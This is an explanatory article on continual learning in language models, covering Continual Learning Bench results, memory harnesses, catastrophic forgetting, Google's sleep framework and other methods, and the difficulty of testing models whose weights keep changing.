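*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI systems, each consisting of a model and its harness, gain from experience in six series of related tasks. The models' weights did not change, so everything the systems learned had to be in text or files that carried over from earlier tasks.

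### Forty questions about one database

One of the six series uses a database of Amazon products and reviews. The system gets 40 questions in plain English and can run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers each one. If it answers correctly after $q$ queries, its reward is

$$r=1-\frac{q}{15}$$

A wrong answer, or one that exceeds the budget, earns nothing.

Nobody tells the system how the database is organised. The column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. One question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. A system that remembers that the electronics reviews are in the table "g2_reviews" and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases needs one query and earns a reward of 0.93. A system that has to rediscover this might need three queries and earn 0.8.

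After question 20, the researchers change the database. Electronics products get a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays, so queries that worked before still run but return outdated prices. Review dates for musical instruments move to separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original dates disappear. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa explained that the system is told about the migration and gets feedback when an answer is wrong. It has to work out which of its earlier findings are still true.

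### Measuring what experience adds

A strong model could earn a high reward on all 40 questions without learning anything from one to the next. Asawa and colleagues therefore also ran each system with a reset before every question and defined gain as the difference between the two rewards. To compare different tasks, they divided the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r^{\,\text{history}}-\bar r^{\,\text{reset}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\,\text{reset}}}$$

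Here $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average reward. The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the system achieved. It is 0% if experience made no difference, 100% if it led to perfect results, and negative if it made results worse.

For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.05 of 40 points on the database task with its history and 8.20 without it. This gain of 13.85 points was 43.6% of the 31.80 points it could have gained.

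Without its history, Claude Code earned only about 0.2 points per question, so it must often have answered wrongly or used most of its queries. The history must therefore have done more than reduce the number of queries by one or two.

### The six tasks

The other five series cover sales forecasting, radio signals, software, epidemiology and poker. The table's last column gives the normalised gain of Sonnet 4.6 when its full history is in the context, calculated from the totals that Asawa and colleagues report.

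| Task | What the system can learn | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 12 yearly sales forecasts for a furniture retailer | How fast sales grow for each kind of product and city | 71% |
| 40 questions about a database | Where the data is and how it is recorded | 25% |
| 90 scans of a radio band | Which channels belong to transmitters that are currently silent | 24% |
| 19 bug fixes in two Python projects | Where the relevant code is and how to test it | 23% |
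| 20 datasets from five studies of an invented disease | What predicts survival in all the studies | 7% |
| 120 poker hands against opponents with fixed strategies | Each opponent's weaknesses | 3% |

The average is 25.4%, the best result of any system, but almost half of it comes from the sales task. In that task, the system gets only one store's sales for the past year, but its files carry over from one forecast to the next, so just saving each year's data should help a lot. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), which includes the sales task in a mixed series, clears these files to stop information from leaking between forecasts.

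Two authors reviewed each task, and then two or three experts in the field judged whether it was realistic, whether its early parts taught something useful for later ones, and whether performance should improve measurably. The experts spent an average of 2.14 hours on each round of review. Their judgments are good evidence that the tasks resemble real work, but weaker evidence that anyone can learn them in the time available. On the epidemiology task, the experts considered the pattern learnable, yet Asawa and colleagues report that no system learned it. The two Python projects are also public, so the models may already have known much of their structure from training, which would leave less to learn.

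### Full history or managed memory

Asawa and colleagues compared several ways of carrying experience forward:

- **Full history** keeps the whole conversation in the context unless it becomes too long.
- **A notepad** holds notes that the model updates at each turn and sees at the next.
- **Mem0** automatically extracts memories at each step and retrieves the ten most relevant ones.
- **ACE** maintains a "playbook" of lessons, which it updates after each question or other item in the series.
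- **Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex** keep one long conversation, with compaction when it grows too long.

| Memory | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 49.6 |
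| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | 13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | 15.2 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. The results are more mixed when comparing systems that use the same model. With GPT-5.4, the full history did much better than the notepad or ACE but no better than Mem0. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad had a slightly higher gain than the full history, though the intervals overlap. The researchers ran Mem0 and ACE only with GPT-5.4, so both may do better or worse with other models.

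Mem0 is more useful here than in Hangman because the visible conversation contains what the system needs, such as the results of earlier queries.

ACE cost more than any other system but gained only 0.02 of a possible 70 points on the radio task, while GPT-5.4 with its full history gained 26. The task requires an exact list of channels, which ACE's playbook of general lessons may not have preserved. ACE did better on the software task, where it earned the highest reward of all twelve systems.

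A memory can also make a system perform worse. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) when it played each hand afresh, but only 115 with its notepad. Asawa suggested in his talk, as an untested intuition, that a model may become confident in what it has already written down, which makes correcting it harder than learning from new information directly.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) supports the idea that repeated rewriting is part of the problem. It examines ACE and similar methods that turn past attempts into lessons. Models scored 17 to 38 points lower when they updated the lessons step by step than when they wrote them from all the experience at once. In each rewrite, the model can drop a useful detail or generalise too far, and the next rewrite starts from the damaged version.

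*SCLATE* (2026) reports better results for memory systems. Over 30 simulated workdays, all ten models did better with every kind of memory than with none. Adding a separate system such as Mem0 to a harness's built-in memory lowered the score in only 11 of 50 comparisons. This is compatible with the results of Asawa and colleagues, who also found a positive average gain for all twelve systems. Managed memory usually beats starting from scratch, but it does not reliably beat keeping the full history in context when it fits.

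### How firm is the ranking?

The differences near the top of the table are too small to show which system is best. The interval for GPT-5.4 with its full history runs from 11% to 29%, which includes the estimates for most of the other systems. Codex has no interval because the researchers ran it only once on most tasks.

These intervals probably understate the true uncertainty. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with its history but only once with resets. In their results for individual tasks, the margin of error is the same for gain as for reward, so it leaves out any error in the reset score. On the epidemiology task, the five systems with GPT-5.4 scored between 0.38 and 1.38 points with resets, out of a maximum of 3.24. Some of this spread may come from differences in the harnesses, but some is probably chance. A system that happened to do badly in its only reset run would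 seem to have learned a lot.

A system can also have high gain because it does badly without its history. On the same task, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of the twelve systems but the lowest reward. Its score rose from −1.58 to −0.78, which was still worse than predicting the study's average survival for every group of patients. Asawa and colleagues therefore recommend looking at reward and cost as well as gain.

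In November 2026, Snorkel AI's online leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed the same twelve systems, but some of its figures differed from those in the paper. Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6 with its full history were tied at 24.1%, and Mem0 (22.4%) was ahead of GPT-5.4 with its full history (18.9%). The figure for GPT-5.4 with a notepad had doubled to 15.6%, while ACE remained low at 7.7%.

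So the results mostly describe models from the first half of 2026. Newer models may manage their notes better, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3. *Routed Continual Learning* tests Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among others, but it mixes several tasks into one stream and sometimes clears files, so its scores are not comparable with the leaderboard. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* describes a different benchmark with almost the same short name, made by Tencent and Fudan University. That benchmark tests whether models can use new knowledge given in their context, not whether they improve over a series of tasks.

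The series are also short, with at most 120 items and often far fewer, so a system can usually keep most of its history. An engineer may work with the same database for years. A model's record of that much work would eventually exceed any context window, and long before then it would contain many outdated facts that could interfere with the current ones. The advantage of keeping everything might therefore disappear in a longer series. Asawa plans to test this with hundreds or thousands of items. He also wants to include systems that update their weights, which the current version leaves out.

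### Keeping old lessons and accepting new ones

A system that learns from experience has to keep what is still useful (stability) and adapt when something changes (plasticity). These goals can conflict. After the database migration, a system that discards all its notes has to rediscover that office products are priced in dollars, while one that relies on all its notes uses the wrong price column for electronics.

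Asawa and colleagues divided each task into phases, such as a new opponent in poker, and split the normalised gain into two parts:

$$\hat g=\underbrace{f\,\frac{\bar r_{\text{first}}^{\,\text{history}}-\bar r_{\text{first}}^{\,\text{reset}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\,\text{reset}}}}_{\text{stability}}+\underbrace{(1-f)\,\frac{\bar r_{\text{later}}^{\,\text{history}}-\bar r_{\text{later}}^{\,\text{reset}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\,\text{reset}}}}_{\text{plasticity}}$$

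The stability part uses the first item of each phase, when the system has to rely on what it learned in earlier phases. The plasticity part uses the remaining items, when the system has some experience of the new phase. $f$ is the share of items that are first in their phase.

By this measure, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system, but it adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and the systems with the full history adapted quickly within a phase. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated exposure to the same phase.

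Poker has five phases in 120 hands, so only five hands count towards the stability figure, and the first comes before the system has any experience to remember. Even a system that remembered everything would get only a small stability score on this task, so the relative size of the two parts is weak evidence of whether a system is better at remembering or adapting.

In the systems' written reasoning, Asawa and colleagues often saw models keep an incorrect early belief about the database even after receiving feedback that their answers were wrong.

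In the sales task, the opposite happened. A model concluded it had overpredicted sales of king-size bed frames in New York, and forecast about 228 a year for the next five years. After the next round of feedback, it concluded it had underpredicted them, and its new forecast rose from 321 to 580. Demand in this task follows stable growth rates, so the model should have combined feedback from several years instead of correcting only the latest error. After the flat forecast, the overall score changed only slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936, because each forecast covers 75 combinations of product, place and year.

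In the epidemiology task, a model failed to use evidence from earlier datasets that would have helped it. By the fifteenth dataset, it had seen several studies that recorded patients' family history, education and other characteristics. The new dataset lacked many of these variables, but the model still had to estimate survival for groups defined by them. It concluded that the definitions "don't apply here", gave all 28 affected groups the same estimates, and earned 0.005 points. More storage would not prevent this kind of mistake, because the model has to recognise that the earlier evidence is relevant.

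### Controlling how the tasks are related

A low gain in a series may occur because the memory works badly or because the earlier tasks contain little that helps with the later ones. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, separate these explanations by controlling how the tasks are related. In their compositional streams, earlier tasks produce partial solutions, evidence or procedures that later tasks can reuse. For example, an agent might first write a function that finds duplicate entries in a list, then get a task in which removing duplicates is one of several steps. Their naive streams don't guarantee that earlier work will be useful.

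Researchers tested memory systems on coding, online research and language tasks. Good and bad memory designs performed about the same on naive streams, which put unrelated problems in a row, but showed clearer differences in how well they learned on compositional streams, where the tasks are related. On naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often brought little gain and sometimes lowered performance. A test made up of unrelated problems could therefore make a good memory system look useless.

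The two benchmarks complement each other. Continual Learning Bench shows whether a system benefits from experience in a series of tasks that resembles real work, but each task can share several features with earlier ones, so it is hard to tell which shared feature helped. The compositional streams show what a system had the opportunity to reuse, but they are more artificial, because real work rarely arrives in an order designed to make earlier results useful.

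Even a correct lesson can do harm if a system applies it too widely. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes an experiment on a series of code repairs that kept the stored skills the same and changed only the range of tasks that could retrieve them. This change alone determined whether a skill that helped with one type of repair raised or lowered overall performance. The same could be true of the database, where the note "prices are in cents" is useful for electronics but leads to hundredfold errors for office products.

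Researchers can find out what a system has learned by testing the same ability several times. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing it before the system has had the relevant experience, immediately afterwards, and again after a controlled change. This gives better evidence than a long series with a single score at the end, because it can show when the system learned something and whether it later lost it. In the database task, the migration did not change dollar prices, so researchers could ask similar questions about those prices before and after it. A fall in accuracy would show that the system had discarded or stopped using a fact that was still true.

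### How people carry lessons over

People also often fail to use what they know. In a 1980 experiment, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked participants how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that would damage healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. Most of these participants did not apply the story to the tumour until the experimenters hinted that it might help.

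This resembles the model's failure on the fifteenth dataset, where it had the useful information but failed to identify it as relevant. The comparison is inexact because two epidemiological studies look much more alike than a story about a fortress and a medical problem do. But the fortress example shows that people can remember a lesson without applying it to a new problem.

People can also hold on to a method for too long. In experiments published in 1942, Abraham Luchins had people measure water with three jars. After several problems that required the same long method, they had to measure 20 units with jars of 23, 49 and 3. Many still used the long method, filling the largest jar and pouring off 23, then 3, then 3 again. People without this practice usually filled the 23-unit jar and poured off 3.

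Luchins's participants still got the right answer with the long method, whereas a system that relies on outdated facts about the database gets wrong answers and receives feedback about them. People might abandon a bad habit sooner under those conditions, but Asawa and colleagues did not test any people. Snorkel AI says it is helping to measure human performance on some of the tasks, though the leaderboard does not include any human results yet.

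There is some evidence that people write better advice for models than models do. *Leaderboard & Analysis* compares four methods by which models develop skills, a form of written advice, for 20 tasks. All four helped, but the best gave only about 45% of the improvement that skills written by people gave. The comparison measures how useful the advice was, so it doesn't show how fast people learn a new task themselves.

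Measuring a person's gain would also require a different experiment, because researchers can't make a person forget earlier questions. One group would answer all 40 questions in order, and a second group would have a different newcomer answer each question. Both groups should be able to take notes, as an engineer normally would.

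## Storing new experience in the model's weights

The systems in Continual Learning Bench kept everything they learned in text or files. A developer could instead train the model on its experience, so that the lessons are stored in its weights and take up no space in the context. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, where training on new material can severely damage what a network learned earlier.

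### One weight, two tasks

A simple example is a network with two weights, whose output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. In task A, the inputs are always 1 and 0 and the output should be 2, so only $w_1$ matters. In task B, both inputs are 1 and the output should be 6, so both tasks use $w_1$.

After training on A, $w_1$ is 2 and $w_2$ is 0. On B, the network outputs 2, which is 4 too low. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Both weights affect the error on B equally, so both rise by 2. With weights of 4 and 2, the network gets B right, but on A it outputs 4 instead of 2.

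Weights of 2 and 4 would have solved both tasks, but weights of 4 and 2 fit the examples for B just as well. One remedy is replay, which mixes examples of A into the training on B. Any rise in $w_1$ alone then causes errors on A, so training settles on 2 and 4.

Another remedy is a penalty on changing the weights that A depends on. IBM describes elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, as one of the best-known methods of this kind. In simplified form, it minimises

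$$L(w)=L_B(w)+\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_i^{A})^2$$

where $L_B$ is the error on B, $w_i^{A}$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on A, $F_i$ estimates how much A depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, $F_2$ is zero because A never uses $w_2$. Training can therefore raise $w_2$ to 4 at no cost, while any change to $w_1$ adds a penalty.

Sparse updates change only a few weights. If training may change only $w_2$, it again ends at 2 and 4.

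In a real model, most weights serve many tasks, so none of these methods works as neatly. Replay needs the old data or a good imitation of it, and the extra training takes time. Penalties protect more weights with every new task, which leaves fewer free to change for later tasks. Sparse updates can disturb old tasks even when the weights learned for those tasks don't change. If the inputs for A were 1 and 0.5, raising $w_2$ from 0 to 4 would change the output on A from 2 to 4, although $w_1$ stayed the same.

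### How the sleep framework works

Google Research's *The sleep framework* (October 2026) presented a method that combines added capacity with a kind of replay. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feedforward part. The feedforward part processes each token separately and stores much of what the model learned in training. The framework replaces it with a chain of blocks that update at different rates, for example every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. Blocks that update more often adapt faster but also overwrite what they hold sooner.

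Suppose the model reads a document which states that a company has moved its warehouse to York. While the model is awake, attention uses the document as ordinary context, and the fast block prepares an update based on it. Sleep begins just before that update, when the fast block is about to lose some of its contents. The model then takes no new input, and the software goes through these steps:

1. It calculates the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
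2. It sets up a student, which is the same model with the new weights. The student lacks the temporary additions that earlier sleeps made to the fast block, but has a small untrained component, called an expert, in the next slower block.
3. The model as it was before the update acts as the teacher. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour, and only the new expert's weights change.
4. The software applies the fast block's update, clears the temporary additions and switches on the new expert.

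If this works, the model can later give the warehouse's location without the document. The fast block also has room for new material again.

The new expert is small because it consists of two thin matrices instead of one large square one. For vectors with 4,096 entries and an inner width of 64, it needs about 524,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. The software can include a limited number of dormant experts from the start and switch them on later, so it doesn't have to enlarge the model during each sleep.

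In step 3, the student trains on text that the models generate themselves, and tries to maximise

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}})\big]$$

Here $y$ is text that the student writes, $D$ measures how far the student's probabilities for each token are from the teacher's, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The reward $r$ comes from an imitation exercise in which the student gets the beginning of a text by the teacher and continues it. The student earns part of the reward if its continuation has the same meaning as the teacher's, and the rest for similar wording. For example, if two 20-token continuations are five edits apart, the wording score is 0.75. Behrouz and colleagues added this exercise because a student trained only to match probabilities had the knowledge but did not use it well.

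In the next stage, which the researchers call dreaming, the model writes training texts about what it has recently learned, while the software routes the computation through randomly chosen experts so that unrelated knowledge can mix in. The software keeps the texts that seem most useful for training, plus a few random ones. It then trains a separate copy of the model on each text and checks whether the copy does better on a set task. The software rewards the model for texts that lead to improvement, so the model learns to write better ones. This method builds on SEAL, an earlier system in which a model also generates its own training material.

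The paper's abstract describes dreaming as working without human supervision, but someone has to choose the tasks that determine the reward. Google's announcement makes clear that people define the training rules, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*.

### Gains and forgetting

Behrouz and colleagues tested the framework on open Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The table compares the framework's best result in each test with that of the strongest alternative. The first two rows show how well a model answers questions about passages it has trained on but can no longer see. The mathematics results are for Qwen3-8B.

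| Test | Starting model | Best alternative | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions after training on one passage | 31.9% | 46.7% | 48.9% |
| Questions after training on 200 passages | 31.9% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics competition | 73.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.1% | 68.1% | 69.0% |
| HMMT 2025 mathematics competition | 42.4% | 45.1% | 46.1% |
| Visual puzzles from ARC | 0% | 72.5% | 80% |

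The gains over the starting model are large for new facts, but most of them come from dreaming. Without dreaming, accuracy was only 35.7% after one passage and 36.2% after 200. SEAL, the best alternative in both rows, achieves most of the improvement.

The ARC result comes from eight puzzles that the researchers selected as solvable. The model generated five dreams for each puzzle, and the score is the share of the 40 dreams that led to a correct answer. The difference between 72.5% and 80% is therefore three dreams.

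The best test of forgetting used two languages that the models had not learned in training, Manchu and Kalamang. The models had to learn one after the other, then translate from each into English. A model that relied on its context did well with one language at a time but lost most of its gains when it had to learn both. Ordinary fine-tuning did even worse on at least one language. With three consolidation stages, the sleep model kept nearly all of its single-language performance, but with fewer stages it forgot more.

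The framework also did better than elastic weight consolidation when models learned to sort customer requests and encyclopedia entries into a growing number of categories. On BABILong, a test of finding and combining facts in very long texts, it scored almost perfectly on texts of up to 10 million tokens. It first needed fine-tuning on the test's format, and all the small models did much worse without that fine-tuning.

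These results suggest that the method can reduce forgetting over a short sequence of tasks, but they don't show what happens to a model's coding ability or general knowledge after hundreds of sleeps. Freezing the old weights doesn't guarantee that the model keeps these abilities, because the new experts still influence its output. Search Engine Journal reported that nobody outside the team had replicated the results.

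Sleep also took about four times as much computation as simple fine-tuning for the same number of training steps. But fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same scores in mathematics, so Sleep can require less computation to reach a given result.

### How much does it resemble human sleep?

Behrouz and colleagues compare today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember the distant past but cannot form new lasting memories. They model consolidation on the replay between the hippocampus and neocortex during deep sleep, and dreaming on REM sleep.

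The framework most closely resembles the brain in dividing labour between a fast store and a slow one, with offline rehearsal to move information between them. The stores themselves are less alike, because the hippocampus and neocortex use different codes, while the framework's fast block uses the same kind of training as the slow blocks and mainly differs in how often it updates.

The hippocampus replays patterns from actual experience, whereas the model rehearses by writing new text based on what it has learned, so a detail it never generates may not reach the slow block. Dreaming also depends on a score for how much each text improves the model, which has no counterpart in the researchers' account of REM sleep.

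People can remember something new before they sleep, and they usually forget old skills gradually. Someone who stops using calculus may be unable to pass an exam ten years later, but learning to drive doesn't make them forget it within a week. The sleep framework tries to reproduce this ability to learn without suddenly losing old skills, but whether it succeeds would tell us little about how the brain does it.

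### Three other designs

The blocks with different update rates come from an earlier project by the same group. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) treat a model as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own rate of change. Their model Hope applies this idea with blocks that update at intervals ranging from 16 to 16 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting*. Hope also uses Titans, a memory module that changes its own weights when the text is surprising, which Google Research's *Titans + MIRAS* calls test-time memorization.

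Hope transfers information between its blocks while it processes text and has no separate sleep phase. With 1.3 billion weights, it scored about 58 on a set of language and reasoning tests, compared with 57 for Titans and 52 for a transformer. These scores are weak evidence of whether it can keep learning over time. Behrouz and colleagues later noted that if one block updates every 1,000 steps and another every 10,000, every tenth update of the faster block coincides with an update of the slower one, and information that neither has passed on can be lost. They introduced a sleep phase partly to save this information before both blocks change.

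**Self-distillation** has a model teach itself. The teacher sees a request $x$ together with a demonstration $c$, such as a worked example of how to process a refund. The student is the same model without the demonstration. It writes an answer, and training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's:

$$\min_{\theta}\; D\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c,x)\big)$$

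This teaches the student to act as if it had seen the example. Because it trains on answers it would already give, its weights tend to change less than if it had to copy someone else's text. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2026 that this caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. The sleep framework is also a form of self-distillation, but its student has extra capacity.

Behrouz and colleagues cite a study in which self-distillation made models less likely to express uncertainty while reasoning and lowered their performance on unfamiliar problems by up to 40%.

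**Test-time training** changes the model's weights while it is working on a particular input. Given a manual for a new programming library, for example, the model might train briefly on predicting the manual's text before answering a question about it. One version, In-place TTT, resets the weights before the next input. This prevents one user's document from affecting another user's answers, but it also erases what the model learned from the input, so for continual learning the method works more like a context than like long-term memory.

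### When is context enough?

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B in situations that differ in what changes. Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, don't change the weights. GEPA rewrites the model's prompt, and ACE keeps the playbook of lessons that Asawa and colleagues also tested.

The researchers measured forgetting over a series of tasks by calculating backward transfer. For every task except the last, they subtracted the model's accuracy just after training on that task from its accuracy on the same task at the end of the series, then averaged the differences. In a series of three tasks, if accuracy on the first falls from 60% to 50% by the end and accuracy on the second falls from 70% to 40%, backward transfer is −20 points.

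In one experiment, the model had to learn to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions. In another, it had to learn facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 without forgetting facts that stayed the same. In a third, it used company reports from 2015 to 2020 to predict whether each company's share price would rise in the next 30 days.

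| What changes | GEPA and ACE | Self-distillation | In-place TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type of task | Learned quickly, then lost much of the gain | Ended at or above the starting level on all three tasks | Little lasting improvement |
| Individual facts | Learned the most changes but damaged other facts | Struggled with the changes and damaged other facts | Little effect |
| Patterns in company reports | Got worse at predicting later years | Got better at predicting later years | No better than before |

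No method did best in every situation. Self-distillation preserved old skills but was bad at replacing facts. Its score for unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well an answer's words match the correct ones. The researchers think this happened because the method blended new facts with what the model had already learned. Their version used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, so the original method might do better.

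Of the methods that change weights, ordinary reinforcement learning adapted best to changed facts. But it got worse at predicting share prices, where the reward is unreliable because good predictions often fail by chance.

Written lessons helped most clearly in a fourth experiment, where an agent had to complete several dependent steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. With an ACE playbook, Qwen-32B's success rate on three-step tasks rose from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning Qwen-8B on successful attempts by a stronger model raised its success rate from zero to 40.0%. These results don't show which approach is better, because the models and sources of experience were different.

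The researchers conclude that prompt-based methods alone are not enough in most of these situations. That conclusion is too broad if it covers all forms of context management. GEPA and ACE compress experience into a prompt or playbook, and ACE was one of the weaker systems in Continual Learning Bench, where keeping the full history often worked better. When facts change, a harness could retrieve the latest Wikipedia article. The results better support the narrower conclusion that a short set of written lessons can't replace training when a model has to learn a new skill or detect a weak pattern in thousands of examples.

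### Reciting a fact and using it

A model that can repeat a new fact may still fail to use it, as Balesni and colleagues found with invented facts.

ImprintBench, which *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces, tests for this difference. Its questions concern recent news, changes to open-source software and users' changing personal histories, and they cover six abilities. Suppose a programming library renames its function "load" to "open_file". The following questions illustrate what each ability involves:

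| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | What is the new function called? |
| Replacing outdated information | Which name should a program use today? |
| Understanding indirect references | What does the function that replaced "load" do? |
| Combining new and old knowledge | How can a program open every file in a folder? |
| Noticing unstated relevance | Why does this old program no longer run? |
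| Knowing what it doesn't know | What will the function be called next year? |

The passage questions used to test the sleep framework mostly resemble the first row. A high score on them wouldn't show that the model can repair the old program when nobody mentions the renaming.

Researchers have found systematic failures both in systems that retrieve text and in systems that train on it. Moving a fact into the weights therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. Keeping the fact in a database doesn't either, because the system must first recognise that it needs the fact.

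### Do models need to learn on the job?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers learning on the job a central ability that current AI systems lack. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he also sets out the case against this view. New employees often take six months to become productive, but a model whose context window could hold those six months might learn the job without changing its weights. Models learn from far fewer examples within a session than in training, and this ability improves as companies train them on more tasks. The high cost of training also matters less if it is spread over billions of sessions.

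Patel replies that this kind of training works best when a model can attempt the same task thousands of times. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program to repair, but can't rerun a court case or an election. Much of the relevant knowledge also appears only when people use the model, such as how a particular company works and which mistakes the model makes there. He thinks discarding that experience is wasteful and storing it in an ever-growing cache is impractical.

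A rough calculation supports his point about the cache. An agent that processes a million tokens per working day would accumulate about 125 million in six months. At Singh's figure of 327,680 bytes per token for Llama-3-70B, the cache would need 41 terabytes. Newer designs may need much less, but outdated facts would still cause interference.

The harness can avoid keeping everything in the context without updating the weights, by keeping notes or retrieving selected parts of the history. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that changes a model's behaviour without training its weights. The system retrieves similar past attempts, estimates which actions worked better than expected, and adjusts the model's output scores to make those actions more likely.

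Patel's argument is stronger for skills than for facts. A note can record where the warehouse is, but it may not be able to express what an experienced lawyer notices in a witness's answer. Compressing many cases into weights might capture such patterns, as it does in ordinary training. The experiment with company reports gives some support for this, but its signal is weak, and near the end of the series few later years were left for testing.

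Others doubt that the question matters so much. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models could transform society even if they never learned continually. This claim is compatible with Patel's view of what the models lack.

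### Was the problem solved in 2026?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, Transformer reports.

According to Turing Post's *Continual Learning Is Back, and It’s About to Put Models to Sleep*, two papers on sleep for language models, one of them Google's, appeared within about a week in May and June. This was progress, but Google's experiments used small models, and Google did not say in its October announcement that any product would use the method.

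Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes Anthropic's own form of dreaming, published on 6 November. Between sessions, Claude reviews its logs and notes, corrects mistakes and reorganises what it has written. This improves the text available to the model but doesn't change its weights.

Anthropic tested it on *Pokémon Red*, where a wrong note about a forest exit had once misled Claude. This time, Claude wrongly noted that a building at a cave's western entrance was on the eastern side, so it thought it had already crossed the cave and repeatedly went the wrong way. During dreaming, Claude checked the note against the exact log and corrected the error. It then crossed the cave and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps.

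Newer models were also better at deciding what to write down. After about 10,000 steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 413 files with almost a million characters of notes and had won one of the game's badges. Claude Fable 5 had ten files with about 43,000 characters and had won four badges. It mostly recorded strategies and rules, since it could read its money and position from the screen.

Whether this solves continual learning depends on what Douglas meant by "satisfying". If revising notes is enough, his prediction looks partly right. If the model has to learn new skills on the job and keep its old ones, nothing described here had done that by early November 2026. The failures on ImprintBench count against his prediction either way.

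### Testing a model that keeps changing

Even if a method prevented forgetting, continued changes to the weights would be a practical problem for developers, who normally test a model before releasing it and rely on its weights staying the same afterwards. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told IBM's online magazine that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users, which makes it harder to keep secure and consistent.

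Suppose a bank has approved a model for answering customers' questions. If the model trains on the day's conversations every night, yesterday's tests no longer fully apply. Some customers might deliberately teach it something false. The bank could save the old weights, repeat its tests after every update, and return to the old version if the new one fails. But the tests cover only a sample of what the model does, so an update could still make it worse in ways they miss.

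Notes can change a model's behaviour overnight too, so the model still needs testing. But a person can read a note, find out where it came from and delete it. Search Engine Journal points out that removing one false fact from the weights without damaging anything else is still an open research problem. A bank might therefore keep new information in notes until someone has checked it, and train the model only on information the model is likely to need for a long time.
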